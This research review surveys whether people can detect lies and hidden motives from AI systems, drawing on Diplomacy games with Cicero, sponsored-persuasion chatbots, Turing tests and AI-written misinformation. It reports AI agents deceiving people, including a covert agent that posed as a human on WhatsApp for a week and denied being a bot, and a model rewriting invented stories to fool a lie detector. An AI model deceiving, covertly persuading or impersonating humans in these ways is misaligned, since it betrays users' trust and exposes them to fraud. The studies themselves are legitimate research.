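Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games of *Diplomacy* with Cicero, the system whose promises Park and colleagues examined. Cicero dates from 2022, so the results describe a much older system than today's agents. With seven places per game, people took 69 of the 168 places and copies of Cicero took the other 99. Some people played more than once. The human players came from *Diplomacy* forums and knew that a computer was playing. They marked every message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and every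 message they received as a truth or a lie.

| Messages | Number | Receiver called it a lie | Sender called it a lie | Detected broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | no record | 53 (0.76%) |
| People to people | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | no record | 273 (5.3%) | 63 (1.2%) |

Wongkamjan and colleagues give lower rates than the table for the lies people told, 0.6 and 3.7 per cent, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. The table divides each count by only the messages sent to that kind of player.

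We can work out how well players detected lies only for the messages between people. Players correctly flagged 5 of the 45 lies, a hit rate of 11 per cent, and wrongly flagged 157 of the 2,231 messages that were not lies, a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent. Only 3 per cent of their 162 flags were correct.

Someone who flagged 162 messages at random would expect to catch 162 × 45 / 2,276 = 3.2 lies, and would catch five or more about a fifth of the time. The sensitivity is

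d' = z(0.111) − z(0.070) = −1.22 + 1.47 = 0.25

This is almost the same as Bond and DePaulo's mean of 0.24. However, with only 45 lies, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so players may have had no ability to detect lies or considerably more than usual. They judged about 91 per cent of the messages correctly, but would have judged about 98 per cent correctly if they had believed every message.

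Players made more than three times as many accusations as there were lies, the reverse of the usual truth bias. They all expected betrayal, and being asked to mark each message kept reminding them of the possibility. This made them suspicious but didn't help them work out which messages to suspect.

The result also depends on who labels the lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked experts to label messages from four of the games. Senders had marked 75 of these messages as lies. The experts labelled only 3 of those 75 as lies, along with 13 messages that the senders had not marked. Players did better when judged against the experts' labels, flagging 5 of 12 lies and 15 per cent of the other messages, which gives a d' of about 0.8. Twelve lies are too few for a reliable estimate, and lies that experts can recognise are probably easier for players to catch too.

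### Why the flags on Cicero have no score

We cannot calculate players' accuracy on Cicero's messages, because nobody recorded which of them were lies. Human players can report when they were lying, but Cicero's messages had no such labels. The 1,005 flags might include most of Cicero's lies or almost none of them.

Cicero's records could help fill this gap. Cicero writes its messages to fit a set of planned moves, and Wongkamjan and colleagues logged such plans to measure persuasion. A message that contradicted the plan behind it would be a good candidate for a lie.

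Counting broken commitments is a poor substitute for having experts identify lies. A program translated each message into the moves it promised, then checked whether the sender made them. Experts labeled 28 of 4,792 sampled messages as lies, and the program caught 20 of them (a recall of 0.71). It also flagged 19 messages that the experts did not consider lies, so about half of its detections were correct (a precision of 0.51).

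Some of the program's errors came from misreading messages. When Italy promised to do something "if Serbia gets dislodged", the program read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also missed lies that didn't mention a move, such as a false offer of an alliance. Even when the program correctly detected a broken promise, the promise may not have been a lie. France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved there, perhaps after changing its mind.

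The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that Cicero broke fewer specific promises per message than people did, but they don't show that it lied less or that players were wrong to suspect it.

These players did not assume that machines are honest, and they had several possible reasons to doubt Cicero more. It may have contradicted itself in ways that looked dishonest. Accusing a machine also has no social consequences, and players were less considerate towards Cicero in other ways. They lied to it more than twice as often as to each other, and Wongkamjan and colleagues think they expected it not to hold a grudge. In a survey after the games, players agreed in 45 per cent of responses that human players communicated transparently, compared with 17 per cent for the AI players.

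### Winning and being believed

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but when it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for suggestions from other people. In separate games between copies of Cicero, being able to send messages made almost no difference to how much territory a copy gained. Cicero won by planning its moves well, so its victories are weak evidence about whether people believed it.

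The same problem affects the evidence from newer models, because studies of similar games often compare win rates. In Avalon, an Evil team works against the other players while pretending to be on their side. *Secret Robot* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, compared Evil teams with different numbers of language-model agents. Teams that included agents did far worse than all-human teams.

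The agents may have lost because people saw through their lies, but they could also lose by voting badly or failing to work with a human partner. Teams with one person and one agent did especially badly, which suggests that cooperation was part of the problem. If poor lying were the only cause, adding a second agent should have made things worse.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares transcripts of human games with transcripts of games between models. It also describes an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people and agents played together in Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. That experiment also compared win rates. Its players had to speak in turn, which may have helped the agents because they did not have to judge when to speak.

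Neither comparison of win rates measures how often people recognise an agent's lie about its intentions. Measuring that would require players to record whom they suspected, and ideally which statements they doubted, before learning anyone's role. The *Diplomacy* players did this, but they were playing against Cicero.

### Hidden motives and professed values

There is little evidence on whether people can detect a model's lies about its values. In the closest experiments, researchers gave a model a hidden aim and later asked users whether it had seemed biased. They did not have users ask the model what it wanted and judge whether its answer was true, so the results only show whether people notice a motive, which is easier to study than whether they recognise a lie about one.

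In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue. Most did not know that the researchers had picked a fifth of the titles at random as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

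Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
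| Chatbot listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did so while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

For the two persuasive chatbots, Salvi and colleagues report the share of people who noticed bias. The other two figures in that column are the detection score divided by how accurately those who noticed bias named the sponsored books.

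Most people missed the sales motive, but those who noticed bias correctly identified sponsored books 80 per cent of the time with the openly persuasive chatbot and 68 per cent of the time with the one that hid its intent. This fits the idea that an unwarned user's main difficulty is thinking to ask whether the chatbot is biased.

If we treat the 10 per cent of people who called the neutral chatbot biased as false alarms, sensitivity (d') is about 0.5 for the openly persuasive chatbot and 0.25 for the subtle one. These estimates are rough because even the neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first, so those people had some reason to call it biased.

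The chatbots promoted sponsored books mostly without lying, and rarely invented facts about a book. More often they praised the sponsored books and either raised doubts about the others or described them flatly. A customer who checked every factual claim could still have missed that a book was recommended because it was sponsored.

In a fifth group, Salvi and colleagues told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and the detection score rose only to 35.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to how the chatbot was arguing.

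People noticed a political slant more often. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss obscure political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The researchers had instructed it to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Of the people who used a slanted version, 54 per cent later said it was likely or definitely biased.

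That figure alone doesn't show that they could detect the slant. Some people may suspect political bias in any chatbot, and Fisher and colleagues' analysis of detection excluded the judgments of people who used the neutral version. If half of those people had also called their chatbot biased, the 54 per cent would reflect general suspicion.

People who said the model was biased moved towards its position about as much as those who did not, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. A person can know that a speaker is biased and still find its points useful, especially on an unfamiliar subject.

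Only about 6 per cent of users asked for the model's opinion when they were learning about a topic, compared with 48 per cent in the budget task, where they were asking for feedback on their own plan. Because many people don't ask, a false statement of values may never come up in ordinary use.

People also notice a motive more often when the model pursues it less subtly. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an adviser with a harmful hidden objective and first tried it on 12 people. They often recognised the manipulation unaided, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. One person in the trial, who had been warned that the chatbot might be manipulative, sensed that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

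In the main experiment, some of the 488 participants saw notices during the conversation that explained the adviser's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the adviser's objective than those of the other participants, and they rated it as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned. The other participants' higher ratings suggest that they had not worked out the adviser's motive, but the ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

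A direct test of whether people can detect lies about values could use a model like the one Cooney and colleagues trained to avoid requests for meat recipes and to deny avoiding them. Some people would talk to that model and others to one without the hidden preference. Both groups would ask the model about its values and judge whether it answered truthfully. This would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for detecting a lie about values.

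### Passing as a person

There is much more evidence about identity, partly because researchers have long used the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The *Diplomacy* players did something similar when they guessed which opponents were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored these guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of machines that players found with the share of their accusations that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first round of moves to 0.81 by the end of the game, and reached 0.77 even for people playing against Cicero for the first time.

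Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, but the F-score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In a typical game with three people, each person faced two other people and four copies of Cicero. A player who called all six opponents machines would have found every copy and been right four times out of six, for an F-score of 0.80. The score's rise during the game could partly reflect players becoming more willing to call opponents machines. Players did treat Cicero differently from people, so they could probably tell them apart to some extent, but the F-score doesn't show how well.

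Turing tests are easier to interpret because the judge knows that exactly one of two speakers is a machine. In a test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then decided which was the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions gave it a suitable personality. They chose Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, 56 per cent of the time with similar instructions. Both models did much worse without them.

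*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 557 pairs of these conversations. Some of the machines had been assigned the personality of an introverted, nerdy student who knew internet culture. Judges were right 39.9 per cent of the time against these machines, compared with 68.5 per cent against machines without a personality, which included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

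A score below 50 per cent means that judges could tell the speakers apart but drew the wrong conclusion. A score of 39.9 per cent corresponds to a d' of about −0.4 under the formula for two speakers, compared with 0.7 for the machines without a personality. The invented student matched the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did. The conversations still contained usable evidence, as GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, chose correctly 89 per cent of the time.

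Neither the judges' knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots was consistently related to their accuracy. The judges were still fooled even though they all knew that one speaker was a machine. Players of the detective game also did no better than chance when one chatbot impersonated a superhero.

Newer models also seem harder to recognise from short written answers. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a model. When the task was to find the model's answer, d' was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When it was to find the human's answer, d' was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5. Participants read the answers but could not ask questions, so the experiment tests whether people recognise a model's writing, not whether they would believe its claim to be human.

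For now, people do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that talk aloud, judges correctly told humans from machines about 73 per cent of the time.

Knowing the person an AI is imitating can help people detect the imitation. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had small groups of middle-school students chat anonymously with AI copies of themselves and vote out the suspected copies. The students became more accurate with practice, even though the researchers gave the copies more personal details on the second day. At first the students relied on how messages were written, but later made more use of what they knew about one another. The copies ran on GPT-4o mini, a small older model. But Schumacher and colleagues cite another study in which friends and family failed to identify an AI imitation 44 per cent of the time.

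### A week with an undisclosed machine

In all these tests, people knew that a machine might be present. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied people who did not know this. The researchers were investigating scams in which criminals build a friendship or romance with a victim over weeks before proposing a fraudulent investment.

The participants thought they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one a person and the other an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent was instructed to hide that it was an AI. It had a detailed life story, waited before replying, split its messages into short bursts and added small typing errors. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversations platonic.

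Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported more trust in the agent than in the human partner (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 10 people (46 per cent) installed the agent's app, and about 4 (18 per cent) installed the human partner's. The two apps were different. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so a practised scammer might have persuaded more people.

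Participants' comments about their doubts are better evidence of whether they believed the partner was human, because agreeing to install an app doesn't show this. Some briefly suspected the agent, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. When it forgot a name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." One participant asked whether it was using AI to answer and believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects.

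After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it. Hindsight may explain why small oddities came to seem like clear signs, but it doesn't fully explain why people chose the right partner, because only about 11 of the 22 would have done so by chance if the conversations had contained no useful evidence.

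A better explanation is that participants had the evidence before the reveal but little reason to use it. The reveal told them that there was a machine to find and narrowed the choice to two partners whom they had known for a week. Their score of 91 per cent corresponds to a d' of about 1.9, far above the usual figure for detecting lies. This fits truth-default theory well, though the sample is small. Judges in the five-minute Turing tests also knew what to look for but still chose wrongly, probably because they had less evidence than a week of messages provides.

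Asking the agent directly whether it was an AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five ordinary questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. No response disclosed that the model was an AI.

Someone who correctly concludes that they are talking to a person can still be wrong about what that person wants. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations after mid-2024, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages, asked for a reply and sent it themselves.

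## Whether AI-written lies are harder to catch than human-written ones

Scam workers who send ChatGPT's replies under their own names may do it only to save time, but they would gain more if people also found a model's lies harder to catch than a person's. Several experiments have compared the two, but in most of them the human and AI texts differ in other ways besides authorship.

### What a fair comparison needs

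A fair test of whether AI-written lies are harder to catch should have people and models write about the same topics, because readers know more about some subjects than others. Most people will reject a claim that the Earth is flat, whoever makes it. The lies should also be written for the same purpose. Someone who posts a false claim online may believe it, while a model may write one only because a researcher asked for it, without being told to make it convincing. The texts should be about the same length, since a longer one has room for more detail, which people tend to take as a sign of honesty.

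Judges shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each statement. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to evaluate justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by models, and found a systematic bias against AI. Judges may therefore doubt a statement just because they know a model wrote it.

Finally, the judges need to see true statements from each author as well as false ones. Suppose they reject 50 per cent of a person's false statements but only 40 per cent of a model's. The model seems to be the better liar, but these invented figures show three different situations that would produce that result:

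| Author | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Model B | 40% | 22% | 0.52 |
| Model C | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |

Judges are worse at telling lies from truths with Model A than with the person. They do as well with Model B as with the person, but they believe Model B more often. They do much better with Model C. A study that used only false statements would report the same 40 per cent detection rate for all three models.

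This requirement is hard to meet for personal stories, because a model has no holidays or weddings of its own to describe truthfully. A researcher can instead have the model rewrite both a person's true story and an invented one.

### Tweets by GPT-3

An early experiment came closer to this standard than many later ones. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, collected true and false tweets on 11 topics, including climate change, vaccine safety and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote half of the tweets, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the rest. The tweets from the two sources were similar in length. Each of 697 respondents saw one tweet per topic and said whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

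| Author | False tweets recognised as false | True tweets recognised as true | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 92% | 72% | 1.99 |
| GPT-3 | 89% | 84% | 2.22 |

People missed 11 in 100 of GPT-3's false tweets and 8 in 100 of those by Twitter users. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.003), and Spitale and colleagues argue that even a small difference matters across a great many tweets. But people also believed GPT-3's true tweets more often than users' true tweets, and by a wider margin. Calculating d' from these figures suggests that people told true tweets from false ones slightly better when GPT-3 had written them. GPT-3's false tweets succeeded a little more often because people were readier to believe its tweets, true or false.

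Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's tweets were easier to read and understand. Respondents took about 20 seconds to judge each one, compared with 26 seconds for a tweet by a person.

The difference in d' may not hold for other tweets, because the experiment used only 55 of each kind. GPT-3 wrote falsehoods on request, but some of the Twitter users may have believed what they posted, which would make their false tweets errors rather than lies. GPT-3 also produced a false tweet for only 80 of 102 requests, and the researchers discarded the other responses.

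Both d' values are much higher than Bond and DePaulo's mean for human lies, probably because many respondents already knew the facts about topics such as vaccines and autism.

### Fake news without true news

Two experiments with later models reached opposite conclusions about fake news, and neither included true statements. In the first, reported in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), ten people labelled news items as factual or nonfactual. They caught 40.7 per cent of false stories that people had written. The researchers also had ChatGPT produce new versions of such stories:

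| Version | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Original by a person | 40.7% |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT's rewrite, with instructions to be more convincing | 24.2% |
| ChatGPT's expansion of a false sentence | 21.4% |

The paraphrases were about as easy to catch as the originals, and the small difference could easily be due to chance, so machine rewording alone had little effect. The rewrites were much harder to catch, but the model was also told to use a serious, calm and informative style for them, which might make true stories more believable too.

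One of the ten judges scored highest on six of the eight kinds of false story, catching 56 per cent of the human-written ones. The experiment included no true stories, so there is no way to tell whether this judge was the most skilled or just the most suspicious.

In the second experiment, reported in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2024), 988 Americans saw 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's statements as less accurate but were about equally willing to share both kinds.

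The choice of statements could explain why GPT-4 did worse. Bashardoust and colleagues took most of the human-written statements from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, so these claims had already attracted attention. They prompted GPT-4 with "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks," without asking it to be convincing. GPT-4 claimed, for example, that the coronavirus spreads only in cold weather or places with low humidity, which many people would have known was false from their own experience of the pandemic.

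### Personal stories

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 505 stories about events in people's lives. Some writers described something that had happened to them, while others invented a story from a short summary of someone else's experience. GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the invented stories to seem true. People rated the stories from 0 (completely deceptive) to 10 (completely truthful).

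| Stories that people compared | Average for true stories | Average for invented stories |
|---|---|---|
| True and invented stories, both as people wrote them | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| True stories as people wrote them, invented ones as GPT-4-turbo rewrote them | 5.88 | 6.34 |

People couldn't tell the original invented stories from true ones. After the rewriting, people rated the invented stories as more truthful than the true ones, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The rewritten stories were shorter, at about 206 words compared with 311 for the true ones, so extra length can't explain why people believed them.

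But this doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo made the lies harder to catch. People already did about as well as guessing on the originals, and the change after rewriting is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo also rewrote only the false stories. If people like its polished style, they might have rated its versions of true stories just as highly.

Rewriting by GPT-4o had a clearer effect in a test of the rule that a story with little detail is probably a lie. When people rated only how detailed each story was, true stories scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the original invented ones. The difference disappeared (−0.04) after Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth and had it rewrite the invented stories. When GPT-4o rewrote them to fool a computer program, the true stories still scored 0.36 standard deviations higher.

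The experiment shows that a model can defeat this rule when given the rule. It doesn't show that a model does so better than a person would, because no human writers got the same instructions. Pfründer and colleagues later had both people and a model rewrite stories from the same collection, but they used a program, not human readers, to judge the results.

### Advice from a person or a model

The quiz by Liu and colleagues is the fairest comparison between humans and a more recent model, because Claude and the paid human partners had the same questions and the quiz takers didn't know which kind of partner they had. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the human partners from the first, using only question types that appeared in both.

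| Partner | False advice followed | True advice followed | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 35% | 85% | 1.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 89% | 1.31 |
| Person, shared question types | 28% | 90% | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek v3, shared question types | 35% | 92% | 1.79 |

Quiz takers followed false advice from both models more often than false advice from a person. They also followed the models' true advice slightly more often, though for DeepSeek that difference could be due to chance. The d' values, which measure how well quiz takers told true advice from false, are close for people and models. DeepSeek's advantage with false advice, like Claude's and GPT-3's, therefore seems to come mainly from people's greater readiness to believe what the model says. Someone who receives only lies is still misled more often by a model than by a person.

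The comparison is unfair because the AI partners wrote much more than the human partners. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and DeepSeek 51, while the humans wrote 14. When Liu and colleagues examined five features of the messages together, Claude's greater word count no longer clearly accounted for its advantage. But an experiment that gave AI and human partners the same word limit would provide better evidence than a statistical adjustment.

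### Mafia games

In the game of Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and pretend to be innocent while the others try to identify them and vote them out. *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Kao, Vats and Davis, compares 28 games played by people with 35 played by copies of GPT-4o, each with ten players, two of them mafia. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day in the game and predicted which two players were mafia.

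| Transcript up to | At least one mafia member found, GPT-4o games | At least one mafia member found, human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |

GPT-4-Turbo found both mafia members in 8 per cent of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13 per cent of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models are better at deceiving than people. A strength of the design is that GPT-4-Turbo had to pick out the liars from innocent players of the same kind. It had to name exactly two players each time, so general suspicion couldn't raise its score.

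The difference is still weak evidence. Even if we treat every transcript as independent, a gap between 52 and 59 per cent would arise by chance more than a third of the time, and many of the transcripts are longer versions of the same game. Human games also had slightly fewer players on average, so random guesses would find at least one mafia member in 40 per cent of human games and 38 per cent of GPT-4o games. The result also reverses on day 4, although few games lasted that long.

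The lower score may reflect poor detective work by GPT-4o's innocent players rather than skilled lying by its mafia. GPT-4-Turbo often based its guesses on who had accused or voted against whom, so poor accusations would have given it less useful evidence.

It is even harder to say what would have happened with human judges. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's, and its games also contained more messages. A typical GPT-4o game had about 29,500 words, which would take a person roughly two hours to read, while a typical human game had about 430. Kao and colleagues point out that GPT-4-Turbo did better with longer transcripts, so the length didn't seem to overwhelm it, but a human judge might well skim or lose track of who said what. To find out, researchers would need to limit GPT-4o to short messages and have people read both sets of transcripts.

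### Recognising the author and recognising the lie

Many studies that seem to show that people can't detect AI lies tested only whether people could recognise AI-written text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested texts by 13 models on 2,340 people. Most of the models released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 403 Japanese participants had difficulty recognising AI-written comments, while a program that analysed style was right 99.8 per cent of the time. In *Lying Blindly* (Heppell, Bakir and Bontcheva, 2024), readers couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT's claims about the war in Ukraine from false claims by people, but the researchers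 deliberately didn't assess whether ChatGPT's claims were true.

None of these results shows whether readers believed what they read. A reader can see that a tweet claiming the Earth is flat is false without knowing who wrote it. In the conspiracy experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI, but its false claims still persuaded many of them.

The clearest evidence that people can recognise false tweets without recognising who wrote them comes from Spitale and colleagues, who asked respondents whether each tweet was false and whether a person or GPT-3 had written it. Respondents attributed 63 per cent of the tweets by Twitter users to a person, and 63 per cent of those by GPT-3, so their d' (a measure of discrimination, where zero is chance) for recognising the author was zero. Their d' for recognising false tweets was about 2.

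Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, also had people rate separately whether a person or a machine had written a news item and whether it was legitimate or fake, using a slider for each. Average ratings of the source were almost the same for human and machine texts. But about 98 per cent of the texts came from machines, so only around 46 of the 2,318 judgments would have been about human texts. The reported numbers also conflict, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five items would have made more than 5,000 judgments. The separate sliders are a useful method, but these problems make the results poor evidence.

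Recognising that a model wrote a text helps readers catch a lie when the truth of a claim depends on who is making it. A model that writes "I have used this vacuum cleaner for a year" is making a false claim, even if the rest of its review is accurate. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) tested whether people could tell real product reviews from model-written ones and concluded that they could not. A reader who mistakes a model's review for a customer's also misses the false claim that the reviewer used the product. But the study counted only AI-written reviews as fake, so it can't show whether they are harder to spot than reviews by people paid to write about products they haven't used.

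## Whether fluent text removes the cues to lying

People may also miss a model's lies because the text gives them nothing to notice. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People judge honesty partly from cues in what a speaker says or writes.
2. Human lies contain cues because a liar has no real memory of the event, has to work harder, or feels fear or guilt.
3. A language model has no such memories, effort or feelings.
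4. Its lies therefore lack the cues, and people cannot catch them.

The conclusion can mean three things, and each predicts a different result for d', which measures how well a judge separates lies from truths.

| Claim | Prediction for people | Prediction for a program trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| A model's lies and truths do not differ | d' is zero | d' is zero |
| They differ in ways that people do not know about | d' is low, but could rise with practice | d' is well above zero |
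| Fluent wording makes people readier to believe | d' stays the same, but people believe more lies and more truths | No prediction |

Typed messages have no face or voice, so lies written by a model should be compared with lies written by people. People already detect written lies poorly, which leaves a model little room to deceive them better. *How fakes make it through* cites research in which people recognised fake online reviews at rates barely different from chance. A judge with the usual d' of about 0.2 is right 54 per cent of the time, so removing every cue would lower her accuracy by only four percentage points. Detection programs could lose more accuracy, since they reach roughly 70 to 75 per cent on human text.

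### Where the cues in human text come from

*Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) describes four theories that predict how a false account will differ from a true one.

According to reality monitoring, true accounts should contain more sensory detail, and false ones more words about thinking. Someone who lived through an event remembers sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, while someone who invents it has to reason about what would have happened.

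Under cognitive load theory, false accounts should be shorter and simpler than true ones. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch how the listener reacts, which leaves less capacity for telling it.

The verifiability approach concerns strategy. Liars avoid details that someone could check, such as a named companion, a phone call or a receipt.

According to the fourth theory, distancing, lying feels unpleasant, so liars distance themselves from the story by using "I" and "me" less often.

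Two accounts of a concert illustrate the cues that the theories describe. The writer who attended mentions the drive to Denver, the Red Rocks theatre and the musician Phil Lesh, while the writer who made the story up describes going to "an outdoor show" to see "my favorite artist". But in a second pair of statements, about taking a daughter swimming, the false one is more detailed. The honest parent describes a weekly class in general terms. The liar describes a plan to go early on Saturday, when the pool is quiet, with an eight-year-old who gets up at five to watch cartoons.

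Such exceptions are common because the cues are weak. Loconte and colleagues report that the total reality monitoring score differs between truths and lies by 0.55 standard deviations. A judge who measured that score perfectly and used nothing else would be right about 61 per cent of the time.

A model that invents specific detail is doing something that practised human liars can also do. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) surveys research on fake reviews and notes that the usual assumption that they lack detail does not hold for those written by experts.

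Reasonable evidence supports the first step of the argument, that people use cues of this kind. In *Calling out fake online reviews through robust epistemic belief*, 380 people each read three hotel reviews, some of them fake. Readers thought reviews were more authentic when they seemed more specific, and believed them less when they seemed more exaggerated. Hartwig and Bond's analysis of human lies also suggests that people use broadly the right cues. Cues matter less when an assistant's user doesn't consider whether an answer is true.

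The theories mostly concern accounts of a person's own experience, plans or opinions. They apply much less to a false date or a made-up drug side effect, because an honest speaker stating the correct fact would have no vivid memory to draw on either.

### What a model lacks when it lies

The third step is partly right. A model that describes a holiday has no memory of one to draw on. It also does about the same amount of computation for each word it writes, so there is no obvious reason for its lies to be shorter or simpler than its true statements.

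But an agent may have a record of what it has done, in a log or earlier in the conversation. The guilty chatbot in the detective game had the facts of the crime in its prompt, so it had to replace a known story with an invented one, as a guilty human suspect does. Keeping up a false story can also be hard for a model. The agent that posed as a person for a week on WhatsApp forgot a name and introduced itself twice.

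A model's fluent lies could still contain cues, even if the model lacks whatever causes cues in human liars. Models learn from text by honest and dishonest people, so they could reproduce the habits of human liars. Training could also give a model's lies features that human lies do not have.

If a model adds vivid detail to everything it writes, detail no longer helps readers tell its lies from its true statements. Testing whether this has happened requires an experiment that includes both.

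### Rewriting stories to fool a program

In May 2026, Pfründer and colleagues had people and a model, Meta's Llama 3.3, rewrite true stories to seem false and invented stories to seem true. A program then judged the rewritten stories. It had been trained on about 4,500 examples to tell true stories from invented ones, and was right 78 per cent of the time on new examples.

People and Llama 3.3 both had to keep each story's meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. They could try up to ten times, and after each attempt they saw the program's classification and its confidence. The researchers used only stories that the program had classified correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence, so that every attacker started with a hard case.

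The study analysed 501 sequences of attempts, 223 by people and 278 by Llama 3.3. To check whether Llama 3.3 was trying to deceive, the study also had it paraphrase the stories once, with no mention of lying.

| Who rewrote the stories | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
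| Llama 3.3, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Llama 3.3 was far better than people at making lies look true, and it reached its best result in fewer attempts (2.4 on average, compared with 4.2 for people). It almost completely failed to make truths look false.

Paraphrasing explains part of this, since ordinary rewording by Llama 3.3 got more than a third of the lies past the program. Some of these stories might have passed after any change, because the researchers had picked cases where the program's confidence was unusually high. Telling Llama 3.3 to make the lie seem true added another 18 percentage points on the first attempt, so the instruction had an effect beyond that of rewording.

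The wording shows why Llama 3.3 could make stories seem true but not false. When people wanted a story to seem false, they used more words about thinking and fewer about the senses, as reality monitoring predicts, and they did the reverse when they wanted it to seem true. Llama 3.3's normal style happens to match the truthful pattern, and it moved every story towards that pattern whatever its instructions. It also raised the reading level by seven to nine school grades, and cognitive load theory links complex language with honesty.

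Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest leaves them without a sense of how lies are worded. On this view, deception for a model means stating false facts, which it could not do here because it had to keep the meaning. However, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 no examples of lies to imitate, and a model given some might do better.

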